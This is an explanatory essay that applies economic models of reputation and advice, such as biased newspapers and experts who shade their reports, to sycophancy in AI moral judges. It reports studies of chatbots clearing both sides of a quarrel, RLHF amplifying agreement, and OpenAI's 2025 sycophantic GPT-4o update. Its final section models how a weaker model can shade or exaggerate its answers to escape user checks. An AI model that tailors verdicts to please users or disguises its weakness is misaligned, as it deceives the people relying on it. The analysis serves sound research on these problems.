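# Why advisors judged by agreement lean toward what their audience already believes, and what follows for AI moral judges

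## What does it mean for an advisor to be judged by agreement?

In economics, an advisor is anyone who reports on a question to an audience that cannot check the answer on the spot. Newspapers, doctors, financial forecasters and AI chatbots are all advisors in this sense. When deciding whom to trust, the audience can often compare the advice only with what it already believed. Since the early 1990s, economists have modeled how this affects the advice. In many of their models, the advisor gains by shading its report toward the audience's beliefs, sometimes even when everyone in the audience wants only the truth. The models are relevant to AI systems because developers train these systems partly on people's approval of their answers. They are especially relevant to the AI moral judge, an AI system that people ask whether an act, a policy or a person is right or wrong, because moral verdicts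 are so hard to check.

### A quarrel told twice

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example of a chatbot clearing both sides of a conflict. A 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner first. The mother describes the same evening as a much-needed night with her coworkers. Given either account, the chatbot answered that the writer was not at fault. The study used 1,000 pairs of texts, each starting with a post from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was to blame. The readers had sided with the original writer in every pair, and the second text retells the conflict from the other side.

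How often a chatbot cleared both parties depended on the product and on whether the researchers used the developer interface (API) or the consumer website. DeepSeek's model cleared both in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% through the website, while ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website. Reddit's readers had found one party in the wrong in every one of these quarrels, so a high rate of clearing both needs explaining. Clearing both is not in itself contradictory, since people can quarrel without anyone being at fault, and Klem and Peters warn against treating Reddit's verdicts as moral ground truth.

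Suppose the mother rates the answer she received. The correct answer to her question is the state, which she cannot observe when the reply arrives. The AI system has a signal, which is private and imperfect evidence about the state. Here the signal is her account of the evening, plus whatever the system's training data contained about families and dinners. The mother's prior is the probability she gave to each answer before she asked. The system's reputation is her belief about whether it is well informed, which she forms after reading the reply.

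Some numbers show how the prior gets into the reputation. Say the mother is 80% sure that she did nothing wrong. She thinks it equally likely that the system is well informed, in which case it always gives the correct verdict, or poorly informed, in which case it is right 60% of the time. By her lights a well-informed system would clear her with probability 0.8. A poorly informed one would clear her with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If the reply is "not at fault", Bayes' rule gives

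P(well informed | "not at fault") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.56) ≈ 0.59.

If the reply is "at fault", the same calculation gives about 0.31. The mother has reasoned correctly and without vanity. Yet a system that gains from her good opinion does better to tell her she is not at fault, even when its signal indicates that she is. That would be conformity, which means reporting something closer to the audience's prior than the advisor's own evidence warrants. Some models instead predict exaggeration, which means reporting something farther from the prior than the evidence warrants.

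The calculation changes if the audience gets feedback, meaning any later information that shows them what the state was. Suppose the mother finds the text message in which she had promised to cook, and accepts that she was in the wrong. A system that cleared her then cannot be the well-informed kind, and its reputation drops to zero. An AI moral judge may never get such feedback, whereas a weather forecaster gets it every morning.

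### Why agreement earns a better rating

The simplest reason advisors lean toward their audience's beliefs is that people enjoy having those beliefs confirmed. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed this in their model of the news market, in which newspapers supply the confirming stories that readers like. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar with chatbots. They gave one language model several sets of instructions, one of which put accuracy ahead of agreement. On a factual test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, that version was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to flatter heavily. People who used these assistants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. However, they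 did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the model without special instructions.

An audience can also take agreement as a sign of competence, as the mother did in the arithmetic above. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, built a theory of newspaper slant on this inference alone. In their example, a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, and a reader who thinks this very unlikely reasonably concludes that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgment.

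Ratings alone rarely show whether people enjoy being agreed with or infer from the agreement that an advisor is good. Naveed and Fain's participants also found the accurate assistant less trustworthy than the one without instructions, but they may have been annoyed by it or sincerely judged it to be worse. Gentzkow and Shapiro make the same point about a well-known 1979 experiment, in which people found studies of the death penalty more convincing when the results matched their own views. Someone who merely applied Bayes' rule would behave the same way, though other researchers often cite the experiment as proof of a taste for confirmation. The difference matters for fixing the problem because people who want the truth have a reason to welcome feedback, which those who want to hear that they were right may prefer to avoid.

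An advisor can also be rewarded for agreement when no audience is present. A developer can fit a scoring formula to people's past choices and train an AI system to score highly on it. If those people tended to choose answers that took the user's side, the formula will tend to favour such answers too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training a model on such a score makes it agree more often with users' false beliefs. The system doesn't need to care about its reputation or know what the audience thinks. The bias starts with people, who chose agreeable answers because they enjoyed them or thought they were good, but once it is in the formula, it also affects users who would much rather be corrected.

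### How approval enters an AI system

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. "Feedback" here means people's approval, which need not reveal the state at all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, people called raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices so that it can score any new answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward the answers that score highly.

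A rater might see two draft replies to the mother's story, one that clears her and one that gently faults her, and choose between them. No step in the procedure checks whether the choice was correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only the better of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

Besides RLHF, developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can verify. AI systems also make some of the comparisons that people used to make, and according to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows how they balance the two sources for their latest models. Training on verifiable problems offers little help with moral verdicts, because no program can confirm that the mother should have cooked. The training signal for those verdicts has to come from somebody's judgment or from a model that imitates it.

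User approval can also influence a company's decision to release a finished model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which relying on approval caused problems in both training and the release decision. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company then tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the user trial was a poor substitute because it measured much the same thing that the new reward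 had encouraged.

### What a moral verdict could be right about

All of this assumes that the mother's question has a correct answer, which can be understood in at least two ways. The state could be a moral fact, which holds whatever anyone thinks of it. Or it could be what the rater would endorse once she knew the relevant facts, had heard the other side and had taken time to think. Philosophers have long argued over these views, but the incentive problem arises under either one.

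The mother can be 80% sure she was blameless and still be mistaken, whether the standard is a moral fact or her own reflective judgment. Even by her own reflective judgment, she can be mistaken today because she rates the reply a minute after reading it and has not yet heard how the evening looked to a hungry 15-year-old. The Bayesian calculation works under either standard. The 0.8 is her probability that she was blameless, or her probability that she would still think so after hearing everything. Either way, the rating rewards agreement with her current opinion, which can differ from the correct verdict. The two would always match only if a verdict were correct for her whenever she already agreed with it, and in that case she would have had no reason to ask.

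The two readings differ on one point, whether the correct verdict can depend on who asks. A single moral fact about the mother's conduct is the same for everyone who asks about it. But if the standard is each person's reflective judgment, mother and child could still disagree after thinking it over with all the facts, and then different verdicts for each of them could both be correct.

A popular vote is a weak substitute for either reading. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used posts from the same Reddit forum. When the top comment and an AI model had both faulted a post's writer, participants in the experiment still judged the writer not to be in the wrong 27% of the time. Scoring an AI system against the forum's verdict therefore also measures agreement, but with a different audience.

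### Tailoring, common slant and tact

A system that clears the mother when she asks and clears the teenager when the teenager asks may be tailoring, which means changing the verdict to suit the person it addresses. Approval can also produce a lean that is the same for everyone. Suppose most raters are parents who think a 15-year-old can find their own dinner. A reward model fitted to their choices will favour the mother, and the trained system will side with her even when the teenager asks. This is common slant, which means leaning toward what most raters believe, whoever is asking. Presenting the story from each side would expose tailoring but not common slant, because the verdict would be the same both times.

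Tact differs from conformity because it changes the tone of a judgment but not the verdict. Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite Reddit comments that faulted the writer of a post so that the comments acknowledged the writer's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated such rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. So raters partly reward tact, and a high rating does not prove conformity.

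An advisor who tries to be tactful can still end up tailoring the verdict to the asker. Isley and colleagues also checked whether a model assigned a person less fault when that person told the story than when a neutral third party did, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference. The leading models they tested scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Simply instructing Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, so its verdicts shifted toward the asker along with its tone. When the model settled on an answer before softening the wording, it scored 0.48.

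The word "sycophancy" can cover both the tone and the verdict, depending on who uses it. Shapira and colleagues mean agreeing with a false belief that the user has signalled. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, mean protecting the user's self-image too much, and their benchmark counts indirect criticism as one form of this. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, mean actively affirming the user's views, and they gave all their test systems the same instructions on tone. A reply that faults the mother very gently could count as sycophantic on the ELEPHANT benchmark but would not under the other two definitions.

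*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the sycophantic behaviours they study by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Explicit agreement with a user's factual error appears in 44 of the papers, while implicit deference to a user's abilities or character appears in one. Two benchmarks rank the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts showed little agreement on which of 24 behaviours were sycophantic.

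The economic models bear most directly on sycophancy in a narrow sense, in which an AI system conforms to the view its user has stated or implied. That sense excludes tact and much of common slant. Ye and colleagues' categories also exclude much of common slant, because they too concern the system's response to its user. A system that tells an angry teenager that the mother is right, because most raters would side with her, is not sycophantic by any of these definitions.

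## Why would an audience that only wants the truth reward agreement?

The mother in the earlier example reasoned correctly and still gave more credit to a reply that cleared her. She assumed that the chatbot, even if poorly informed, simply reported what its evidence indicated. But an advisor that can foresee how its audience will judge it may change its report, and an audience that knows this will read the report differently. Gentzkow and Shapiro (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2006) worked out where this adjustment ends for a single newspaper whose readers want only the truth.

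Other economists had already noticed the incentive outside the news business. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) credits Canice Prendergast with describing it in labour markets in 1993, and Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak with doing so in financial markets in 1996.

### The newspaper and its readers

Suppose the newspaper reports on whether a tax cut created jobs. The state is R if it did and L if it didn't. Readers share a prior θ, the probability they give to R before reading the newspaper. θ is above one half, so they lean toward R.

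The newspaper is one of two types, and readers don't know which. A high-quality newspaper knows the state and reports it. A normal newspaper only gets a signal, r or l, which matches the state with probability π, and it can print either R or L whatever the signal was. Readers initially believe the newspaper is high-quality with probability λ. They update this probability after seeing the report, and the updated probability is the newspaper's reputation. Its future profits rise with its reputation.

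Readers have a decision to make, such as how to vote, and the decision goes well only if they are right about the state of the world. They get no pleasure from having their beliefs confirmed. Gentzkow and Shapiro also assume that π is greater than θ, so an honest report from a normal newspaper is strong enough evidence to change a reader's mind.

### Why a contrary report looks like a mistake

Bayes' rule gives the newspaper's reputation after any report:

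P(high | report) = λ × P(report | high) / [λ × P(report | high) + (1 − λ) × P(report | normal)]

The report affects the newspaper's reputation only through the likelihood ratio, P(report | high) / P(report | normal). Reputation rises when the ratio is above one, meaning a high-quality newspaper is more likely than a normal one to print the report, and falls when the ratio is below one.

Readers expect a high-quality newspaper to print R with probability θ, because that is how likely they think R is. They expect an honest normal newspaper to print R with probability θπ + (1−θ)(1−π), the sum of its chances of reporting R correctly and by mistake. The first probability is higher by (2θ−1)(1−π), which is positive whenever readers lean toward R (θ > ½) and the normal newspaper sometimes gets things wrong (π < 1). The likelihood ratio of high-quality to normal is therefore above one for a report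 of R and below one for a report of L.

Suppose θ = 0.7 and π = 0.8. Out of 100 stories, readers expect R to be true in 70 and L in 30. An honest normal newspaper correctly prints R in 56 of those 70 and wrongly prints R in 6 of the other 30. It therefore prints R 62 times and L 38 times, while a high-quality newspaper prints R 70 times and L 30 times.

More than a third of the normal newspaper's L reports are mistakes, compared with about a tenth of its R reports, so a reader who sees an L report has reason to doubt that the newspaper is high-quality. If she initially put the chance that it is high-quality at 0.5, she would lower it to 0.44 after an L report and raise it to 0.53 after an R report.

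*Supplemental Appendix to "Media Bias and Reputation"* (Gentzkow and Shapiro 2005) extends this inference from single-letter reports to reports of any kind, such as a long article. It assumes only that a report is stronger evidence about the state when it comes from a high-quality source than from a low-quality one. Under that assumption, the more a reader believed in R beforehand, the more highly she rates a source whose report supports R.

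The general result compares readers with different priors who see the same report. It doesn't establish that every agreeable report earns more than every disagreeable one. Gentzkow and Shapiro need the more specific assumptions about the newspaper to show that.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

The example so far assumes that the normal newspaper is honest. Suppose readers expect this and never get feedback, and the newspaper receives an l signal. Printing L would leave it with a reputation of 0.44 and printing R with 0.53, so it prints R. Honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium, which requires that the newspaper does as well as it can given readers' expectations and that those expectations are correct.

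Always printing R can't be an equilibrium either. If readers expected normal newspapers to do that, they would conclude that any newspaper printing L was high-quality. Printing L would then raise a newspaper's reputation to 1, so every normal newspaper would want to print it.

The equilibrium lies in between. A normal newspaper that gets an l signal prints R with some probability b, which is the share of contrary signals it suppresses. The two reports must earn the same reputation, since otherwise the newspaper would always choose the better one. They earn the same when a normal newspaper prints R exactly as often as a high-quality one does:

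θπ + (1−θ)(1−π) + b × [θ(1−π) + (1−θ)π] = θ

The expression in square brackets is the probability of an l signal. Solving for b gives

b = (2θ−1)(1−π) / [θ(1−π) + (1−θ)π].

In the example, the newspaper gets an r signal 62% of the time but needs to print R 70% of the time. It makes up the 8-point difference by printing R in some of the 38% of cases in which its signal is l, so b = 0.08 / 0.38, or about 21%. Gentzkow and colleagues derive the same formula by setting the two reputations equal.

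The suppressed share grows as readers become more confident. With π still at 0.8, it is zero for readers at 50% confidence, about 9% at 60%, and about 29% at 75%. Better evidence reduces the share. If the normal newspaper's signal were right 90% of the time, readers at 70% would lose about 12% of contrary signals instead of 21%.

The misreporting doesn't improve the newspaper's reputation. Readers know that normal newspapers misreport and allow for it, so they still give even odds on quality after either report. A newspaper that secretly became honest would lose nothing. But if readers came to expect honesty from normal newspapers, an R report would once again earn more than an L report, and newspapers would again be tempted to misreport.

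Readers can't fully undo the damage by discounting what they read. When a normal newspaper reports honestly, an R report makes R about 90% likely. If the newspaper sometimes reports R after receiving an l signal, that falls to 84%, and readers can't tell which R reports followed an l signal. An L report from a normal newspaper still makes L 63% likely, but the newspaper publishes fewer of them.

### How much feedback would restore honesty?

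Now suppose that with probability μ readers learn the state after the report, before they settle on the newspaper's reputation. A high-quality newspaper is never wrong, so a newspaper's reputation falls to zero if readers learn that its report was wrong. If they learn that the report was right, its reputation rises above λ, whichever state it reported.

In this case, Gentzkow and Shapiro's Proposition 1 gives a unique equilibrium, in which a normal newspaper prints R whenever its signal is r and misreports some share of its l signals. That share shrinks as feedback becomes more likely, and it is zero when feedback is certain. Even a small chance of feedback determines which signals the newspaper misreports. Without feedback, both reports earn the same reputation whatever the signal, so the newspaper would have no reason to suppress l signals rather than r signals.

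Advisors can become honest again even when feedback is well short of certain. The thresholds below are new calculations from Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, not figures they published. The calculations again use θ = 0.7 and π = 0.8, with even odds on the advisor's quality and a payoff that rises linearly with reputation.

Suppose readers expect honesty and the newspaper has an l signal. If no feedback comes, misreporting gains it

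0.530 − 0.441 = 0.089.

If feedback does come, a correct report earns a reputation of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.556 and an incorrect one earns zero. Let p be the probability the newspaper itself gives to L after seeing its signal. An honest report earns 0.556 × p on average and a misreport earns 0.556 × (1−p), so misreporting loses it 0.556 × (2p−1). The newspaper prefers honesty if

μ × 0.556 × (2p−1) ≥ (1−μ) × 0.089.

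The chance of feedback, μ, needed to keep the newspaper honest depends on what it believed before it got its signal. If it thought R and L equally likely, an l signal makes it 80% sure of L (p = 0.8), and misreporting loses 0.333 when feedback comes. It then reports honestly once μ reaches 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.333), or about 0.21. If it started with its readers' prior of 0.7 on R, the same signal makes it only 63% sure of L. Misreporting then loses 0.146, and the threshold rises to about 0.38. A newspaper that shares its readers' views needs a higher chance of feedback to stay honest because it expects to lose less by agreeing with them.

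Below these thresholds, feedback still helps. If readers learn the truth one time in ten, the newspaper that began with an open mind suppresses about 12% of contrary signals, and the one that began with its readers' prior suppresses about 17%.

According to *Spin Cycle*, Chicago Booth's plain-language account of the research, Gentzkow and Shapiro expect little bias on subjects where the outcome soon becomes clear, such as weather and sports. They expect more in coverage of foreign wars, tax policy and global warming. A moral verdict that someone rates a minute after reading it is an extreme case, with μ at or near zero.

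All of this assumes that feedback is equally likely after either report. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, point out that earlier models of reputation also assume this, but people may instead check the answers that surprise them. Suppose readers check every L report and never check an R report. A newspaper that began with an open mind and has an l signal is 80% sure that L is correct, so printing L earns it 0.8 × 0.556 = 0.444 on average. Printing R still earns 0.530, so the newspaper does better by misreporting its signal, even though readers check every contrary report.

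Checking only the agreeable reports works much better. The same newspaper would then risk its reputation by printing R after an l signal, and readers would need to check only about 21% of R reports to make it honest. The threshold for checking both kinds of report is almost the same, so nearly all of the incentive to be honest comes from checking the reports that readers already believe and have the least reason to doubt.

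### Who would gain if someone could enforce honesty?

Suppressing contrary signals hurts readers because only contrary reports change what they do. Someone who is 70% sure of R and has no newspaper acts as if R were true. If her prior is accurate, she is right 70% of the time. Following an honest normal newspaper would raise that to 80%, while following one that suppresses 21% of its contrary signals would raise it to about 78%. The suppression therefore removes roughly a fifth of the benefit of following the newspaper.

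The newspaper can lose too. Gentzkow and colleagues consider what would happen if normal newspapers had to report their signals truthfully. Their reports would be worth more, so more people would read them and current profits would rise. Future profits could rise or fall, because honest reports would reveal something about the newspaper's quality. In the example, a normal newspaper's average reputation would slip from 0.500 to about 0.496. When high-quality newspapers are rare enough, the gain in current profits outweighs any loss in future profits, so enforced honesty would raise the newspaper's total profits without making any reader worse off.

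The newspaper can't obtain this gain by promising to be honest. Readers don't see its signals, so they can't tell whether it has kept its promise, and the temptation to break it is strongest when they believe it. To show that a normal newspaper had misreported, an outside enforcer would need to see its notes as well as the printed story, because even an honest normal newspaper is wrong 20% of the time.

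Misreporting therefore doesn't require a publisher with a political agenda or readers who enjoy flattery. Gentzkow and colleagues' baseline model has neither, and it also leaves out reputation. Its readers have no lean, and its newspapers can commit to a reporting policy in advance. The newspapers report truthfully because that attracts the most readers.

### When the evidence comes in degrees

Real evidence is rarely a simple r or l. A reporter looking into the tax cut might find anything from a faint hint that it failed to overwhelming proof. Gentzkow and Shapiro extend the model to signals of varying strength, while keeping the report to R or L. The newspaper then prints L only when the evidence for L is strong enough, and R otherwise. The surer readers are of R, the stronger the evidence for L must be before the newspaper prints L. As feedback becomes more likely, weaker evidence is enough.

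The newspaper suppresses only weak contrary evidence. Suppose the signal follows a bell curve in each state and points to the correct side 80% of the time, readers are again at 70%, and feedback is very rare. By the model's logic, the newspaper still suppresses about 21% of contrary signals, but now it suppresses the weakest ones. It prints L once its evidence would make someone who started undecided about 62% sure of L.

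This version makes it harder to say that readers are worse off, because that depends on whether their prior deserves the weight the newspaper gives it. If R and L are equally likely, the newspaper's report is right about 79% of the time, compared with 80% if it had always printed the side its evidence favoured. But if readers are correct to start at 70%, its accuracy rises to about 82%. Weak evidence against a well-founded belief usually shouldn't overturn it, so a one-word report that ignores such evidence can be more accurate.

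People who want the truth might also choose an agreeable source because they expect its summary to be more useful to them. Gentzkow and colleagues trace this idea to work by Randall Calvert in 1985, which Wing Suen extended in 2004. A reader who acts on a one-word report, L or R, has in effect delegated her decision to the newspaper. She would like it to print L only when the evidence would have changed her own mind, so a reader who leans toward R prefers a newspaper that leans the same way. This preference doesn't depend on any conclusion about the newspaper's quality.

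Newspapers that serve such readers have a reason to set the cutoff where their readers want it, but no reason to misreport what they found. Gentzkow and colleagues warn that this may not be good for readers whose priors are mistaken. If we observe only that people choose like-minded sources, we can't tell whether those people are judging quality by agreement or looking for a useful summary.

### What the result depends on

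The main model assumes that the high-quality newspaper is honest. Gentzkow and Shapiro also let it choose its reports to protect its reputation, as the normal newspaper does. The original equilibrium still exists. The high-quality newspaper knows the true state, so feedback gives it a stronger reason to be honest than it gives a normal newspaper. Other equilibria also appear, but most are unstable, meaning that a small change in the newspaper's behaviour would push it further from the equilibrium instead of back towards it.

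However, one kind of bad equilibrium is stable. If readers expect both types to print R every time, they learn nothing about quality from an R report. If they also take an unexpected L report as proof that the newspaper is normal, neither type will risk printing one. Gentzkow and Shapiro set this case aside as uninteresting because the reports would be worthless to readers. That is reasonable for a theory of newspapers that people pay to read, but an audience and its advisors could still end up in this equilibrium.

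The newspaper also knows its own quality, so a normal newspaper knows that it is imitating a better one and that its signal may be wrong. According to Cheng and Reshidi, other models of expert reputation give different results, depending partly on whether experts know how good they are.

The assumption that π exceeds θ means that the normal newspaper's signal is also its best guess, even if it shares its readers' prior. The assumption fails in the mother's case, because she was 80% sure she was blameless and a poorly informed system was right only 60% of the time. If that system shared her prior and honestly reported its best guess, it would clear her whatever its signal, because the signal would be too weak to outweigh the prior. Only a well-informed system could then reply "at fault", so she should trust it more for having disagreed with her. The earlier calculation gave the opposite result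 because the poorly informed system reported its raw signal without weighing it against the prior.

When a question has only two possible answers, a noisy source that reports its signal contradicts the audience's prior belief more often than a perfectly informed source would, so agreement is a sign of quality. Cheng and Reshidi contrast this with questions whose answer is an estimate. Suppose readers expect the tax cut to have created 100,000 jobs. An analyst with poor data should stay close to that number, because the data give little reason to move away from it. An analyst with excellent data will sometimes have good reason to report 20,000 or 300,000. A bold estimate is then a sign of good information, so an advisor who wants to seem well informed may gain by moving away from what its audience believes.

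## Does a concern for reputation always push advice toward the audience's view?

Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper becomes honest once its readers are likely enough to learn the truth, but other advisors don't, even when their audience is certain to learn it. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied an expert who wants to seem well informed and whose audience always learns the truth after hearing her report. They found that her concern for reputation almost always keeps her from reporting exactly what she saw. In most of their examples, she leans toward the audience's prior. But if she knows how good she is, and the audience expects her best estimate rather than her raw evidence, she leans away from the prior.

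### Betting on the prior

In the basic model the expert doesn't know how good she is. She and her audience hold the same beliefs about her ability, t, which runs from 0 to 1. The simplest version has two states and two signals, and her signal matches the state with probability (1 + t)/2. An expert with t = 0 might as well toss a coin, and one with t = 1 is always right. Write Et for her average ability, as everyone judges it before she speaks, and q for the prior probability of one of the states. She can report honestly in equilibrium only if

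(1 − Et)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + Et)/2.

The upper limit is the chance that her signal is right, and the lower limit is the chance that it is wrong. So she can be honest only if her signal is reliable enough to outweigh the prior. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper met this condition because its signal was right 80% of the time and its readers were only 70% sure.

The mother's chatbot is an expert of this kind if it doesn't know whether it is well informed. A well-informed system is always right and a poorly informed one is right 60% of the time, so at even odds its signal is right 80% of the time and Et is 0.6. Honesty then requires q to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the mother is 85% sure she was blameless, the chatbot starts from the same prior, and its signal indicates that she was at fault. By Bayes' rule,

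P(blameless | contrary signal) = (0.85 × 0.2) / (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) ≈ 0.59.

Now suppose the mother will definitely learn the truth later. The chatbot's reputation will be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625 if its reply proves correct and zero if it proves wrong. Its average reputation is therefore about 0.37 if it clears her and about 0.26 if it faults her. With feedback, the chatbot does better by giving the answer that is more likely to be right. When the audience is confident enough and the advisor shares its prior, that answer agrees with the audience even after contrary evidence.

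Clearing her is the chatbot's best guess, so this is hardly a lie, but the mother never gets the evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the report carries no information in equilibrium outside the range where honesty is possible. An honest account of the signal would have moved her from 85% to either 96% or 59%. Instead, she stays at 85% whatever the chatbot tells her. A drop to 59% wouldn't have reversed her opinion, but it might have prompted her to ask her child how the evening had gone.

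Experts report honestly inside the range only because a signal with two values doesn't allow small adjustments. Most evidence comes in degrees, so an expert can shade it slightly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty then fails for almost every combination of prior and payoff. Any combination that permits it is arbitrarily close to one that doesn't.

Suppose everyone expects a tax cut to have created 100,000 jobs, and an analyst's survey points to 300,000. The survey and the prior expectation deserve equal weight, so her best estimate is 200,000. Her audience expects her to report the raw survey figure and will later judge the survey by how close that figure was to the truth. She therefore does best to report 200,000 as the survey's result, which moves her report toward what the audience already believes. If the audience takes the 200,000 for raw data, it averages that figure with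 its prior of 100,000 and settles on 150,000.

A rational audience that understands the incentive won't make this mistake. In equilibrium it allows for the shading, so it isn't misled on average, but it loses detail. In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model evidence whose strength varies continuously and find that the expert can convey at most two distinct messages in equilibrium. She can convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength. If the audience's prior is strong enough, she can't convey even the direction.

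The expert stays honest in two special cases. In the first, the audience has no prior leaning, so she has nothing to lean toward. In the second, her signal is either exactly right or worthless. For example, a witness who either read a licence plate correctly or is guessing can't improve her chances of being right by changing a digit.

### When a bold answer looks like skill

Experience often teaches experts how good they are. Suppose strong experts are right 95% of the time and weak ones 70%, and each expert knows which she is. The audience is 85% sure of R. After an l signal, a strong expert thinks L is 77% likely, while a weak one still thinks R is 71% likely. If every expert reported her best guess, only strong experts would ever report L. An L report would then prove that the expert was strong, so weak experts would start reporting L too.

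In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, weak experts with an l signal sometimes report L against their own best guess. They publish no figure for this example, but their model implies that weak experts do this about half the time, given even odds on strength and a payoff that rises linearly with reputation. This exaggeration happens even though the audience always learns the state. In this version, the strongest experts are always willing to contradict the audience, so some information gets through however confident the audience is.

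The same thing happens with estimates. If the audience expects each analyst's best estimate, it takes a figure far from the expected 100,000 jobs as a sign of excellent data, so every analyst gains by reporting a figure a little farther from 100,000 than her evidence warrants. Ottaviani and Sørensen show this for bell-curve beliefs and experts who know their own precision. But if the audience expects raw signals, the same experts go back to shading their reports toward the expected figure. So the direction of the distortion depends on both what the audience thinks it is hearing and what the expert knows about herself.

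Other economists had already found exaggeration in business decisions. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modeled a manager who invests in a project over several periods and wants to look like a fast learner. He exaggerates his own information at first, but eventually becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information arrives. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) counts this model and Levy's (2004) as cases in which a concern for reputation pushes reports away from the audience's prior. Its own single-speaker model can produce the same result, with the quack exaggerating.

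In all of these models, an advisor benefits from resembling a good advisor. This encourages conformity when good advisors agree with the audience more often than bad ones do, and exaggeration when good advisors agree less often.

### A model that is worse than advertised

Cheng and Reshidi apply this reasoning to AI companies. A company advertises what its model does best, such as mathematics. A user with a tax question can't tell whether the model is equally good at tax. The company wants her to think that it is, but agreeing with her earns the company no reward in itself.

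The user and the company share a prior about the state, a bell curve centred on the answer the user expects. The model's signal is the state plus random error. The signal's precision, β, is the weight the model's best estimate gives to the signal, with the remaining weight on the prior. If β is 0.3 and the signal is 10 units above the user's expectation, the best estimate is 3 units above that expectation. Cheng and Reshidi write βH for the precision the company advertises and βL for the model's actual, lower precision in the user's domain.

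A model that is as good as advertised reports its best estimate. For the weaker model, the company chooses in advance a policy that turns each estimate into an answer. Cheng and Reshidi compare this to training, which settles how a model answers before any user asks a question. The user knows the policy but not which model she is facing. She sees the answer and may check it, which reveals the true state. She then updates her belief about whether the model is as good as advertised.

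In their main example, βL is 0.3 and βH is 0.97. If the user's prior has variance 1, a model's best estimates have variance β and its remaining error has variance 1 − β. The advertised model's answers therefore vary almost as much as the truth and typically miss it by about 0.17. The weaker model's honest answers stay much closer to what the user expected and typically miss the truth by about 0.84.

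Let t be the distance from the user's expectation to the weaker model's own estimate, and r the distance from her expectation to the answer it gives. An honest policy sets r = t. The company chooses the policy that minimizes

Loss = D(Q‖P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (r − t)²] / (2v).

Here α is the probability that the user checks the answer, and E denotes the average over all the estimates the model might reach. Q is the distribution of answers the company's model gives, and P is the distribution of answers the advertised model would give. The relative entropy D(Q‖P) measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they match. D₀ is the average damage from checking an honest answer, and v is the variance of the advertised model's error, here 0.03.

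The first part of the loss arises even if nobody checks the answers, because overly timid answers reveal that a model is weak. The second part arises because a weaker model tends to miss by more, so a check adds to the loss even when the answer is the model's own estimate. The third part is the additional loss from a check when the company has moved the answer away from that estimate.

In the example, D₀ is about 9.6. The user's confidence enters the calculation as the logarithm of the odds that the model is as good as advertised, so an average check divides those odds by roughly 15,000. This gives the company a strong reason to avoid checks.

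### How checking changes the direction

Suppose first that the user checks every answer with the same probability. The company then can't influence how often checks occur, so it only has to balance looking like the advertised model against the errors that checks expose. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the best policy multiplies every estimate's distance from the prior by the same factor, which is always above one.

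Without any checks, the factor is √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.80, so the weaker model's answers range exactly as widely as the advertised model's. The factor falls to 1.19 when the user checks a quarter of the answers and to 1.06 when she checks all of them. If she expects 100,000 jobs and the model's honest estimate is 150,000, it reports about 190,000 with no checks, just under 160,000 with a quarter checked, and 153,000 with everything checked.

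Some exaggeration always remains because the harm from the extra error grows with the square of the exaggeration. A very small exaggeration therefore does almost no harm, but the advisor already gains from the closer resemblance.

But people may check surprising answers more often. Cheng and Reshidi model this by assuming that the user never checks an answer that exactly matches her expectation. The probability that she checks rises steeply as answers move away from her expectation, then levels off at 25%.

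Under this rule, the company's best policy shades the model's estimates toward the prior when they fall within about 1.4 standard deviations of the user's expectation, as about 85% of them do. It still exaggerates estimates farther out, because the probability of a check has almost stopped rising there, so a bolder answer is only slightly more likely to be checked.

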